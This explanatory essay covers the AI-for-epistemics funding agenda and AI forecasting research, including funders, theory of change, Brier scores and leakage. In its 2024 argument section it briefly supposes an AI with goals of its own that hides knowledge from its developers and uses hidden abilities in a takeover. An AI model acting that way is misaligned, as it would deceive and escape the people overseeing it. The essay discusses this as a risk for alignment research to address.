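# The AI-for-epistemics agenda: what it funds, why, and whether it can work

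## What AI for epistemics is and who pays for it

AI for epistemics is work to make AI systems better at tracking the truth, and to build AI tools that help people reason, forecast, check claims and make decisions. "Epistemics" comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, but AI researchers and their funders use it more loosely to mean how well a person or institution forms beliefs. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an April 2026 article from the Oxford research group Forethought, puts both kinds of work under the label. The first includes training a chatbot not to flatter its users, and the second includes building a program that marks unsourced sentences in a journalist's draft.

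The clearest example is a forecasting system. Someone types in a question with a definite answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and gets back a probability with reasons. In the usual design, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude runs inside a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to hand parts of the job to helper AIs. For the user, it is much like any other chatbot but slower and more expensive. Once June arrives, anyone can check whether the bill passed and score the forecast. Researchers call an independent signal like this "ground truth", and they can train or test a tool against it.

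Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for grant applications that opened in 2025, describes "fact tracers" that search for a claim's sources, then for the sources behind those. Suppose a newspaper reports that a third of teenagers sleep badly because of their phones. A fact tracer might find that the figure came from a press release, which took it from a charity's report, which took it from an online poll of 400 volunteers. The tracer need not judge whether the figure is right. A "fact-checker" adds that verdict, which is harder to test because deciding how much the poll proves takes judgement, while anyone can look up whether the report cites it.

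AI could also advise officials. Suppose a minister weighing a carbon tax asks what its overall effect would be. That question is too vague to forecast, so the AI adviser breaks it into measurable ones, such as what emissions would be in five years with the tax at a given rate and without it. It then estimates the answers and sets out the best case against the option the minister already prefers. Ground truth is scarcest for this use, because the country will either pass the tax or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts like these first among the remaining challenges. Coefficient Giving's intended users are lawmakers and senior officials like the minister, as well as the scientists and executives who develop risky technologies.

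### The three main bodies

Forethought is a non-profit company in Oxford, with a staff of about fourteen, that studies how the world might get through the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. The philosopher William MacAskill is one of its founders. It began work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025 with money from two wealthy donors whom it did not name. Private individuals still fund it, according to Forethought's *About us*, and Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) put the baseline budget for 2026 at $4.1 million. The group contributes arguments and designs to the AI-for-epistemics agenda, starting with Lukas Finnveden's essay for Forethought, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Epistemics has never been its main interest. The fundraiser's list of likely research topics for 2026 included AI-enabled coups, the character of AI systems and the governance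 of space, but no epistemic tools, although Forethought published several designs for such tools in February 2026.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of the three funders. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Most of its grant money still comes from the fortune Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. When it changed its name, it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can contribute to.

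Coefficient Giving came to AI for epistemics through funding human forecasting. Its AI governance team had already made grants to groups such as Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities for future events, when Benjamin Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced that forecasting had become a separate grant area with two full-time staff. The announcement did not mention AI tools, which became prominent with the 2025 call, for which Coefficient Giving planned grants of about $8–10 million in total. The fund behind the call has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though Coefficient Giving continues what it regards as key forecasting grants through other funds.

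The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) is younger and much smaller. Its sister organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The foundation starts new organisations by finding leaders, providing seed money and helping with early operations. An endowment from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, funds the institute, which takes no donations from AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no separate account of the foundation's income. In an interview that Daniel Filan (2025) published in February, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said the foundation had two staff, had launched one AI policy group and had taken over a project on animal extinction from the institute, but he did not mention tools for reasoning.

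Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* invited applications by 9 June 2025 for a twelve-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation's term "AI for human reasoning" is broader than "AI for epistemics" because it includes tools that help groups negotiate and act together. The episode notes to *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better*, a Future of Life Institute podcast with Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, list collective fact-checking, scenario planning, standards for honest AI and better coordination as areas of this work.

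The three bodies' judgements are not independent. Coefficient Giving recommends Forethought to donors in its network, though Good Ventures decided in 2025 that Forethought did not fit its preferences. A newer source of money, the Epistemics Fund, was taking applications by late 2026. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* lists the fund's sponsor as Ought, the non-profit that first developed the research assistant Elicit.

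### A chain of six links

Charities and their funders use the phrase "theory of change" for the chain of steps by which they expect a grant to lead to a better outcome in the world. A charity that hands out mosquito nets has a short one. The nets arrive, families sleep under them, fewer mosquitoes bite, fewer children die, and researchers can go and measure every step. The chain for AI for epistemics is longer:

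1. Funding produces a tool.
2. The tool would not have come as soon, or been as good, without the funding.
3. The tool really tracks the truth.
4. The people who make large decisions use it and trust it.
5. Their decisions improve.
6. The improvement outweighs any help the work gives to deceivers or to AI progress in general.

Grant money can be wasted at link 2 without anyone noticing. If an AI company would have released the same fact-checker half a year later, the grant only made it available half a year sooner. That gain, in time or in quality, is the tool's counterfactual speed-up. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to fix gross errors such as invented court cases on their own, since customers object to them, and wants philanthropic money to target subtler biases that don't hurt sales.

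Failures at links 3 and 4 make each other worse, because a misleading tool does more damage if ministers trust it than if nobody uses it. Forethought uses "epistemic misalignment" for tools that steer beliefs away from the truth in ways their users and makers fail to detect. This can lead to what it calls "trust lock-in", where a tool that doesn't deserve trust keeps its users because early adoption reinforces itself.

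Aguirre's experience suggests that link 5 is harder than it looks. He started Metaculus alongside the Future of Life Institute, partly to give the institute forecasts to plan with, but he told Filan that it had been surprisingly little use for that. He said that once a question is carefully defined, it hardly ever matters to a decision whether the answer is 70% or 80%, and that the useful part was working out exactly what to ask. He allowed exceptions, and believed that a few people had left Ukraine because Metaculus gave war a much higher probability than most observers did. This is one man's account of one organisation, but he is the founder and had good reason to hope that the forecasts would be more useful.

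Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chance that they all hold is the product of their conditional probabilities. If each of the first five has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8^5). If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all five hold falls to about 3%.

Link 6 is a comparison, and a little algebra shows why it is demanding. Write B for the value of the better decisions and H for the harm that the work does by helping deceivers or speeding up AI. Both depend on the grant having produced something that would not otherwise have existed, so links 1 and 2 drop out. But the good has to pass through three more links and the harm does not: a set of forecasting questions can help a company train a stronger general model whether or not any official ever opens the forecasting tool. With p₃, p₄ and p₅ as the probabilities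 of links 3 to 5, the grant does net good in expectation only if

p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × B > H

If each probability is 50%, B must be more than eight times H. The formula may be too favorable, since it assigns zero value to a trusted but misleading tool, which could do net harm.

Coefficient Giving considered the danger of speeding up AI and judged the net effect of its call more likely to be positive. One of its reasons was the modest scale of the funding. This is a weak reason, because a smaller grant reduces both the benefit and the harm without changing whether the net effect is positive. Its other reason, that the money would go to particular downstream tasks and not to improving the underlying models, does affect the ratio of benefit to harm.

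### Differential technological development and the bitter lesson

Link 6 rests on an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He called it "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many powers had the weapons. Bostrom later argued, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that as long as research continues, humanity will eventually acquire most of the important capabilities that are possible. If so, preventing a technology forever is close to hopeless, but developing defences against it first may be feasible.

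AI for epistemics aims to develop protective tools, such as forecasters and fact tracers, faster than general AI advances. Finnveden based his 2024 case on this idea. The tools and general AI depend on the same models, so a grant has to widen the gap between them. It does what Bostrom asked for if it brings good advice forward by six months and general AI by a day, but it gains nothing in this respect if it brings both forward by six months.

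"The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, bears on link 2. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looked back over seventy years of AI research and observed that methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years trying to encode what strong players understand, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching huge numbers of positions. The same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton called the lesson bitter because human knowledge does help for a while and satisfies the researchers who build it in.

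A grantee can spend a year writing a scaffold that turns today's model into a decent forecaster, and next year's model may do as well without one. In November 2026 Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. Although this is an informed observer's rough estimate, and the systems come from start-ups rather than grantees, it suggests that a good scaffold gives a lead of months rather than years.

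Whether it is worth paying to get epistemic tools months earlier depends on what happens in those months. Forethought argues that if AI progress becomes very fast, the exact order in which abilities arrive may matter a great deal, and that waiting until the tools are trivially cheap to build could mean acting too late. It also expects that once AI systems do most of the research and programming, anyone with a large enough computing budget will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly (link 1). The harder problems will then be making the tools accurate on questions where nobody can check the answer (link 3) and getting people to trust the tools that deserve it (link 4).

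### Main events, January 2024 to late 2026

- January 2024: Finnveden publishes a first list of project ideas on epistemics.
- 19 February 2024: Open Philanthropy makes forecasting an official grant area.
- 23 August 2024: Finnveden's essay on what matters in AI for epistemics appears.
- March 2025: Forethought launches publicly and makes its case for AI tools against existential risk.
- 14 July to 3 October 2025: FLF runs its fellowship on AI for human reasoning.
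- By November 2025: Open Philanthropy opens its call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 19 December 2025: *A Full Epistemic Stack* appears, FLF's plan for layered infrastructure that records where claims come from.
- 6 February 2026: Coefficient Giving's call closes.
- 9 to 11 February 2026: Forethought publishes design sketches for epistemic tools.
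- 25 February 2026: Coefficient Giving announces the winding down of its Forecasting Fund.
- 30 March 2026: the Forecasting Fund ceases activity.
- 1 April 2026: Forethought publishes *AI for AI for Epistemics*.
- By November 2026: AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.
- Late 2026: the Epistemics Fund takes applications.

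## 2024: the argument for improving AI's judgment ahead of its other abilities

Lukas Finnveden made the case for AI for epistemics twice in 2024. In January, Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, listed things people could do in case AI transforms the world within about ten years, from building research tools to drafting laws against AI persuasion. The August essay for Forethought is narrower. It mostly concerns technical projects, though he considered work on honest communication and well-placed trust no less important. Between them, the two texts make an argument with four premises:

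1. Most catastrophic risk from AI comes from mistakes that better-informed people would avoid.
2. What people do in the next few years will affect, for a long time, how well society reasons with AI.
3. Researchers can improve AI's judgment ahead of its more dangerous abilities.
4. Small, early projects can help with this before larger efforts make them pointless.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems seizing power from people. Almost nobody powerful wants that, so he thinks that if it happens, the most likely reason is that the people in charge underrated the danger. He calls such mistakes "unforced errors". In the August essay for Forethought, he wrote that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen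 about 20% of the time.) He makes the same argument about human extinction, without a number.

The estimate that the risk would halve is one person's judgment, and it applies only if everyone who matters is well calibrated. A grant would achieve much less. If the risk is 10% and universal good judgment would cut it to 5%, a tool that gets the world a twentieth of the way there would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Given the stakes, that could still be worth funding.

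The premise also holds only if the true risk is fairly high. Finnveden's other big worry is a race in which each side thinks the gap between winning and losing is on the same scale as the gap between losing and an AI takeover, so they may accept some risk of takeover to avoid defeat. He was fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. If the evidence supported only 2%, well-informed leaders might race anyway, and a takeover that followed would not be the result of an error of this kind.

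Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops estimation and forecasting software, had similar hopes. In June 2024 he claimed that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes, and that organizations with better judgment would probably fight fewer wars. But eight months later, in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) argued that major decisions go wrong more often because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than because of a lack of intelligence. Often someone has already recommended the right decision and been ignored. If so, better forecasts would often be ignored too.

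Finnveden offers a partial answer. He agrees that politics and self-interest distort beliefs, but thinks this distortion depends on ambiguity, because people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. An executive who wants to release a risky model can call the danger speculative while experts disagree. That is harder to do when a forecaster with a long public record puts the danger at one in five. Neither Finnveden nor Gooen offers data on how often clear evidence overcomes a strong interest, and the first premise depends heavily on this.

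### Why not wait

In January, Finnveden gave two reasons not to leave the problem to later AI systems, even though they will give better advice than today's. First, the advice might come too late, because AI may become able to create dangerous technologies before it can advise on how to handle them. The second reason is path dependence, the idea that early steps limit which later ones are possible. He gives several mechanisms for this across the two texts.

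One is a feedback loop in which people with poor enough judgment can't tell which methods deserve trust, so they stay with bad ones. In his example, people ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, some of which are correct, and never change their minds again.

He also points to what he calls a veil of ignorance. On many controversies nobody yet knows which side AI methods will favor, so opposing parties might agree now to give those methods weight. Once the methods produce answers, the losing side will have a reason to call them unreliable. Early agreement could benefit an institution like the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s as a non-partisan source of figures. He suggests a similar agency that would use AI to advise on policy.

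He also worries that AI companies might put nearly all their early investment into technical research instead of continuing to improve their systems as forecasters and strategists. Another worry is unequal access. If one company or governing party gets strong AI advice long before its rivals do, nobody can check how it uses that advice.

These stories are plausible but have little evidence behind them, as Finnveden acknowledges. He can imagine companies going either way on investment, but admits that this may only reflect his own ignorance. He also concedes that the companies would not neglect the area forever, since very capable general systems will be easy to apply to questions of judgment. The remaining concern is a delay, which could be harmful if it comes at the wrong moment.

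The veil of ignorance is a better argument for urgency, because it lifts permanently, topic by topic, as AI systems give their answers. An informal agreement that parties made beforehand probably wouldn't survive the first unwelcome answer, though an agency with a legal mandate might.

### Three contrasts

The third premise says that AI's judgment can get ahead of its other abilities. To say what "ahead" means, Finnveden uses three comparisons.

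He wants AI to be good at persuading people of true things, relative to how good it is at persuading them of anything. Imagine a chatbot that can persuade 60 of 100 doubters of a true claim about a vaccine and 20 of a false one. An upgrade that raises both figures to 90 makes it more persuasive, but no better at persuading people of the truth than of a falsehood. The August essay for Forethought cites an early test, called "web of lies", in which the models of the time seemed much better at persuading people of truths. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test of models that companies have long since replaced.

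Finnveden also wants AI to be better at understanding the world than at building new technologies. Understanding includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. For example, designing a new virus counts as building, and estimating how likely it is to escape from a laboratory counts as understanding. He suspects, but is not confident, that improving AI's understanding relative to its ability to build would make accidents and misuse less likely.

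The third comparison is between the knowledge developers can use for their goals and the knowledge an AI can use for its own. His example is an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only a list of projected prices. If the AI had goals of its own, it could draw on everything it knew, including things that would surprise people.

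Several lines of alignment research aim to close this gap. "Scalable oversight" uses AI to help people check work they couldn't check alone. "Weak-to-strong generalization" studies what happens when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. "Eliciting latent knowledge" means getting a model to report what it knows even when training can't directly reward honesty.

The last contrast also explains why Finnveden, in the January text, preferred to bring out abilities that models already have rather than give them new ones. He thought a hostile AI could probably use its hidden abilities in a takeover anyway. He admitted that better ways of drawing out abilities could also speed up AI research, so he recommended working on useful, neglected targets such as forecasting rather than on coding, which is riskier and which companies have their own strong reasons to improve.

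### Can understanding get ahead of building?

This matters to a funder only if money can advance one side of a comparison faster than the other. Finnveden gives four reasons to think that understanding and building need different methods, though he grants that all four have exceptions.

Building things usually gives better feedback than trying to understand them. Code runs or crashes within seconds, while someone who advises on a treaty may wait ten years to find out whether the advice was good. The delay is much shorter in short-range forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 52,000 questions about recent events, all with known answers. Their small model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched much larger commercial ones. So researchers know how to improve one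 part of understanding, the part where feedback is nearly as good as in programming.

Building also lends itself to precise mathematics. An engineer can calculate in advance whether a bridge will hold, which nobody can do for a ceasefire. Here too there are exceptions. Much of biology, which Finnveden counts as building, has no equations that precise, and weather forecasting, a kind of prediction, has very good ones.

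Still, there is direct evidence that forecasting needs some methods of its own. A popular way to train models to reason, called GRPO, has a model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show why this division is a mistake when the right answer is a probability. In effect, the model learns to report

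q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / σ(k)

where q(k) is the probability that the evidence supports for outcome k, and σ(k) is how much the attempts' scores would vary if k happened. (The full formula adds a small constant to σ.)

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model's forecasts cluster around 70%. The penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so near 70%, small differences between forecasts change it by an amount proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Dividing each outcome's probability by that amount gives 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 for "yes" and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 for "no", so training pulls the model towards 2.33/2.76, or about 84%. Once it gets there, the same calculation gives a target of about 92%. The model drifts towards certainty about an event that is only fairly likely. Certainty does no such harm on a mathematics problem, where the answer is either right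 or wrong.

In experiments, the division made the model's probabilities worse, but the outcome it rated most likely was about as accurate as before. This supports Finnveden's claim that understanding needs different methods, though the methods differ only slightly. The fix removes one step from a method that became successful in coding and mathematics, and researchers have removed the same step for other purposes too.

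His third reason is that technology is modular, whereas understanding means combining messy information from many fields. That seems right to me, but it may weaken the case for funding, since a broad general model is well suited to combining information in this way.

 

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from several models given the same research notes. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Replacing GPT-5 with the newer Gemini 3 Pro for the final forecast, an example of general progress in AI, improved the score from 0.149 to 0.134. Breaking questions into sub-questions, a technique aimed specifically at forecasting, produced a smaller improvement, from 0.141 to 0.132 for Gemini 3 Pro on a sample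 of 500 questions.

Finnveden's last reason is that understanding is more political, so it takes more work to correct for bias. This is probably the best reason to fund separate work, since training a model to write better code does nothing about its political slant. Forecasting projects address this reason least, because they need questions with undisputed answers, and political bias does most of its damage on disputed questions.

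Gooen doubted in 2024 that anyone could separate progress in AI epistemics from progress in general capabilities. He wrote that many developments in AI epistemics are ordinary improvements that make language models better general reasoners. He worried less than Finnveden about the consequences, because developers could use their own epistemic tools to judge whether further progress was worth the risk, and stop if it wasn't. That safeguard works only if the tools are accurate on a question with no ground truth and developers accept an answer that would end their project.

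The spillover researchers have measured so far is fairly benign. Chandak and colleagues found that training models on forecasts also made them better calibrated on unrelated tests. To learn whether AI's understanding is improving faster than its ability to build things, researchers would have to measure how much the same training helps with coding and AI research.

### The objection that bigger efforts will overtake the work

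Finnveden himself raised the main objection to the fourth premise. It is easy to make AI a better forecaster for a while, but he expected much of that work not to matter after a couple of years. More computation might bring the same improvement, as the bitter lesson suggests, or companies with far more money might do the work better. Gooen thought the most likely way for non-profit projects to fail was to have no impact, perhaps because the large AI companies would end up doing all the useful work.

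The August essay for Forethought gives three replies. Researchers should choose work that benefits from more computation, such as ways to generate large amounts of training data. They should avoid what industry already wants, such as better general agents. And they can pursue what he calls an indirect strategy. A direct strategy tries to make future AI better at reasoning, so it fails if the work goes out of date. An indirect one uses demonstrations and tests to show AI companies and governments what is coming, so that they invest and prepare, and this can work even if the demonstrations later go out of date.

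### One project, carried out

One of his favorite projects was to have AI write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. Good questions take people a long time to write because they must leave no doubt about what would count as "yes". Automating this would let researchers test and train forecasters on more questions than people could write. His main worry in 2024 was that the models weren't quite good enough yet.

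About a year later, in autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used AI agents to write forecasting questions, with support from Coefficient Giving. They gave the agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, as starting points. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents added precise rules for deciding the answers. Further agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could look up the result. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, such as whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighters in the country by the end of 2025.

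In January 2026 three copies of an agent looked up each answer, and a different model broke ties. An expert checked 100 of the results by hand and found four errors. Three of the 100 questions had no proper answer. From this the team estimates a rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% for questions written by people on Metaculus. At 13 minutes a question, checking the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

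The questions have weaknesses. About 70% of the answers were "no", partly because large institutions rarely do what they have announced within three months. A forecaster who knew only that rate and always answered 29% would score about 0.207, much worse than the best model's 0.134. The agents also had trouble confirming that obscure events had not happened, such as the US Treasury adding five names to a sanctions list, because a lack of search results proves little.

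Waiting months for answers is too slow for training, so Chandak and colleagues built a system that writes forecasting questions from news articles that already contain the answers. From a Guardian live blog, for example, it wrote a question asking who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. For the training set, it generated about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles published up to April 2025, and kept 52,183. More than 40% of the questions it had selected hinted at the answer, and training with those hints left in made the model worse at forecasting.

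Questions can still contain clues after the hints are removed. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so yes-or-no questions made from them tend to have the answer "yes", according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and a forecaster who knows their source has an unfair advantage. Asking "who" instead of "whether" avoids this bias towards "yes", but the question about Ukraine still reveals that parliament will confirm somebody.

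A related project on Finnveden's list was "past-casting", in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened using only what people could have known beforehand. The hard part is dating the evidence, since websites update old articles. He suggested checking old copies of the web, reading the dates in a page's code, or having an AI guess the date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the first two methods to date 18.8 million news articles. It replays 1,568 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the future, and lets an AI forecast each one as of several past dates.

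Researchers have carried out this part of the program fairly well, but the events in these tests mostly play out over weeks or months. Finnveden expected no ground truth to train on for anything more than a year ahead. He hoped that researchers would learn from shorter forecasts which kinds of argument tend to be right, then apply those lessons to longer ones. Bosse and colleagues list conditional questions, the kind a minister would ask about a carbon tax, as future work.

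### How the replies have held up

The advice to choose work that benefits from computation looks good. Any fixed set of questions becomes outdated once newer models are trained on the answers, but Chandak and colleagues can repeat their method on newer articles.

Targeted training also still improves forecasts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on past events and improved its Brier score on the Forecast-Dojo events from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the errors over all the options, so the numbers are higher than usual.) But the best of the twelve models the Forecast-Dojo team tested scored 0.546 without such training, and the betting market scored 0.498. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report that a small trained model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256 on 265 questions, at about 5% of the cost. A gap that small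 is effectively a tie, and Opus 4.5 was at least nine months old. For now, training mostly makes forecasts cheaper, which would matter if officials wanted thousands of them.

Industry no longer neglects the area, if it ever did. *AlphaBet* comes mostly from researchers at Amazon. Chandak and colleagues, who are academics, published their method a month before FutureSearch published its own. When several groups reach an idea within months of each other, no single grant can have brought it forward by much.

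The indirect strategy is the hardest to judge. Finnveden wondered whether a forecasting demonstration would impress people who were already forming a view of AI by using it. He also knew that judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of events that can't be predicted from large datasets, had never become widespread among people. He expected AI forecasting to spread more easily, because AI developers already rely on numerical measurements and AI's advantages over human experts would eventually be too large to ignore.

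AI forecasters are now good enough to serve as a demonstration, even though all twelve models in the Forecast-Dojo test trailed the betting market. The clearest response has come from researchers and from funders who were already interested. Open Philanthropy, for example, was paying FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests before the August essay appeared. This fits what Gooen wrote in 2025, that people often ignore forecasts even when they bear on a decision. He expected that if forecasting systems became 50% more accurate, many people would take time to notice.

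## 2024 to 2026: forecasting as the first tool to be funded

Funders supported forecasting first because it had the most ground truth of any part of the agenda. They could pay for a tool, wait a few months and see how accurate its forecasts were.

Forecasting also had decades of research behind it. In the 1980s, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He began collecting experts' predictions and checking which came true. His 2005 book reported that specialists predicted barely better than chance. His 2015 book described a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better. So when language models became good enough to test, researchers already had carefully worded questions, ways to score the answers and a human standard to compare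 the models with.

Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme in February 2024. Tereick, who led it, wanted forecasting to improve high-stakes decisions. He hoped to fund projects that get decision-makers to use forecasts, and projects that produce accurate forecasts on questions that could change their choices. He admitted the team did not yet know which type was most promising, and said it would probably try several while it kept supporting research and the wider community of forecasters. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had often put probabilities on the results they expected from grants, and the new team managed that work too.

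Those goals depend on links 4 and 5 of the chain, where decision-makers use the tool and then decide better. Link 3, accuracy, is much easier to measure, and some of the money went into measuring it. Open Philanthropy funds *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test of AI forecasters, with a grant that keeps it running until at least mid-2027. Most of the team works at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock.

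### How an AI forecaster works

In early 2026, Metaculus asked AI systems whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A language model can't answer this well from memory because the relevant news is more recent than its training text, so the system searches first. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes an early design in which a model writes queries for a news service, throws out irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. For the OpenAI question, it would help to find reports that the company had hired banks, and to know how long other firms took to file after doing so.

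Newer systems do more research. The company Cassi's forecaster splits a question into smaller ones, then filters what it finds for relevance and date. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, and its maker says it also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question.

Next, the model reasons its way to a probability. Metaculus runs some bots of its own and gives them all the same prompt. Before the model gives a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could turn out to be yes. Metaculus adds in the prompt that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

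A single run can go badly wrong, so most systems make several and combine them. Karger and colleagues gave three models three prompts each, all written by superforecasters, which produced nine forecasts per question. Suppose three runs on the OpenAI question give 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 20% and the ordinary average is 30%. Another method works with odds, which are the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". It multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

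(0.111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.35

Odds of 0.35 correspond to a probability of about 26%.

Combining forecasts works when forecasters make different errors, which partly cancel out. AI models often make similar errors. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and agreed on the most likely result in 92% of them. Adding weaker forecasters can also make the combined forecast worse. In Metaculus's spring tournament, teams of two to ten of the best bots did better than the top bot alone, but teams of thirty or more did clearly worse.

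The last step is calibration, in which the developer checks old forecasts against what happened. If events that the system put at 26% happened only 17% of the time, the developer can have it lower such forecasts to 17%. Halawi and colleagues found that training a model on forecasts and pooling its answers improved calibration without a separate correction.

### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

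B = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The formula rewards honesty. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when f equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Forecasts of 90% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25, so exaggerating by twenty points worsens the score as much as hedging by twenty.

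The term p(1 − p) reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove, and it varies between questions. Harford contrasts an easy question, whether Scotland will declare independence within a couple of weeks, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore aren't directly comparable, and a system that scored 0.18 on one test may be better than one that scored 0.12 on another.

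ForecastBench now reports results on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, adjusted for question difficulty. Apart from that adjustment, the index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so an index of 69 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.096.

### Leakage

If someone asks a current model whether a nuclear weapon was detonated in 2023, the model doesn't need to forecast, because its training text includes news from 2024. Researchers call this problem "leakage". The model has information from after the events it is tested on, which makes it look like a better forecaster than it is. The usual safeguard is to ask only about events after the model's cutoff, the date its training text ends.

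That safeguard can fail. Karger and colleagues point out that published cutoffs may be inaccurate and that later rounds of training can add newer facts. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help much either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites experiments in which models told to "forget" recent events did not forecast as if they were ignorant of them. Web searches can also expose a model to later information.

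Even a little leakage can matter when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of eleven analyses, discusses the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast (lower is better). The system's developers measured leakage in 1.65% of its search results, but a system can read many results for each question, so leaks could affect a larger share of questions. Leaks would explain the whole 0.003 lead if they had turned a typical score of 0.15 into a perfect 0 on just one question in fifty.

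The cleanest solution is to ask only about the future. ForecastBench uses questions whose answers are not yet known, and developers receive them 24 hours before their forecasts are due. The drawback is the wait for results.

### From 2024 to mid-2025, people were clearly ahead

Halawi and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting sites. The best plain model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, so searching, training and pooling forecasts had closed about half the gap with the crowd. When the system answered only the kinds of question it was good at, it beat the crowd.

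Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported something closer to a tie in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). The median forecast of twelve language models scored 0.20 and a human crowd scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the test had only 31 questions, and the scores varied a lot. By the same standard, the human crowd was not significantly better than a forecast of 50% on every question. So the result is weak evidence that the models had caught up with people.

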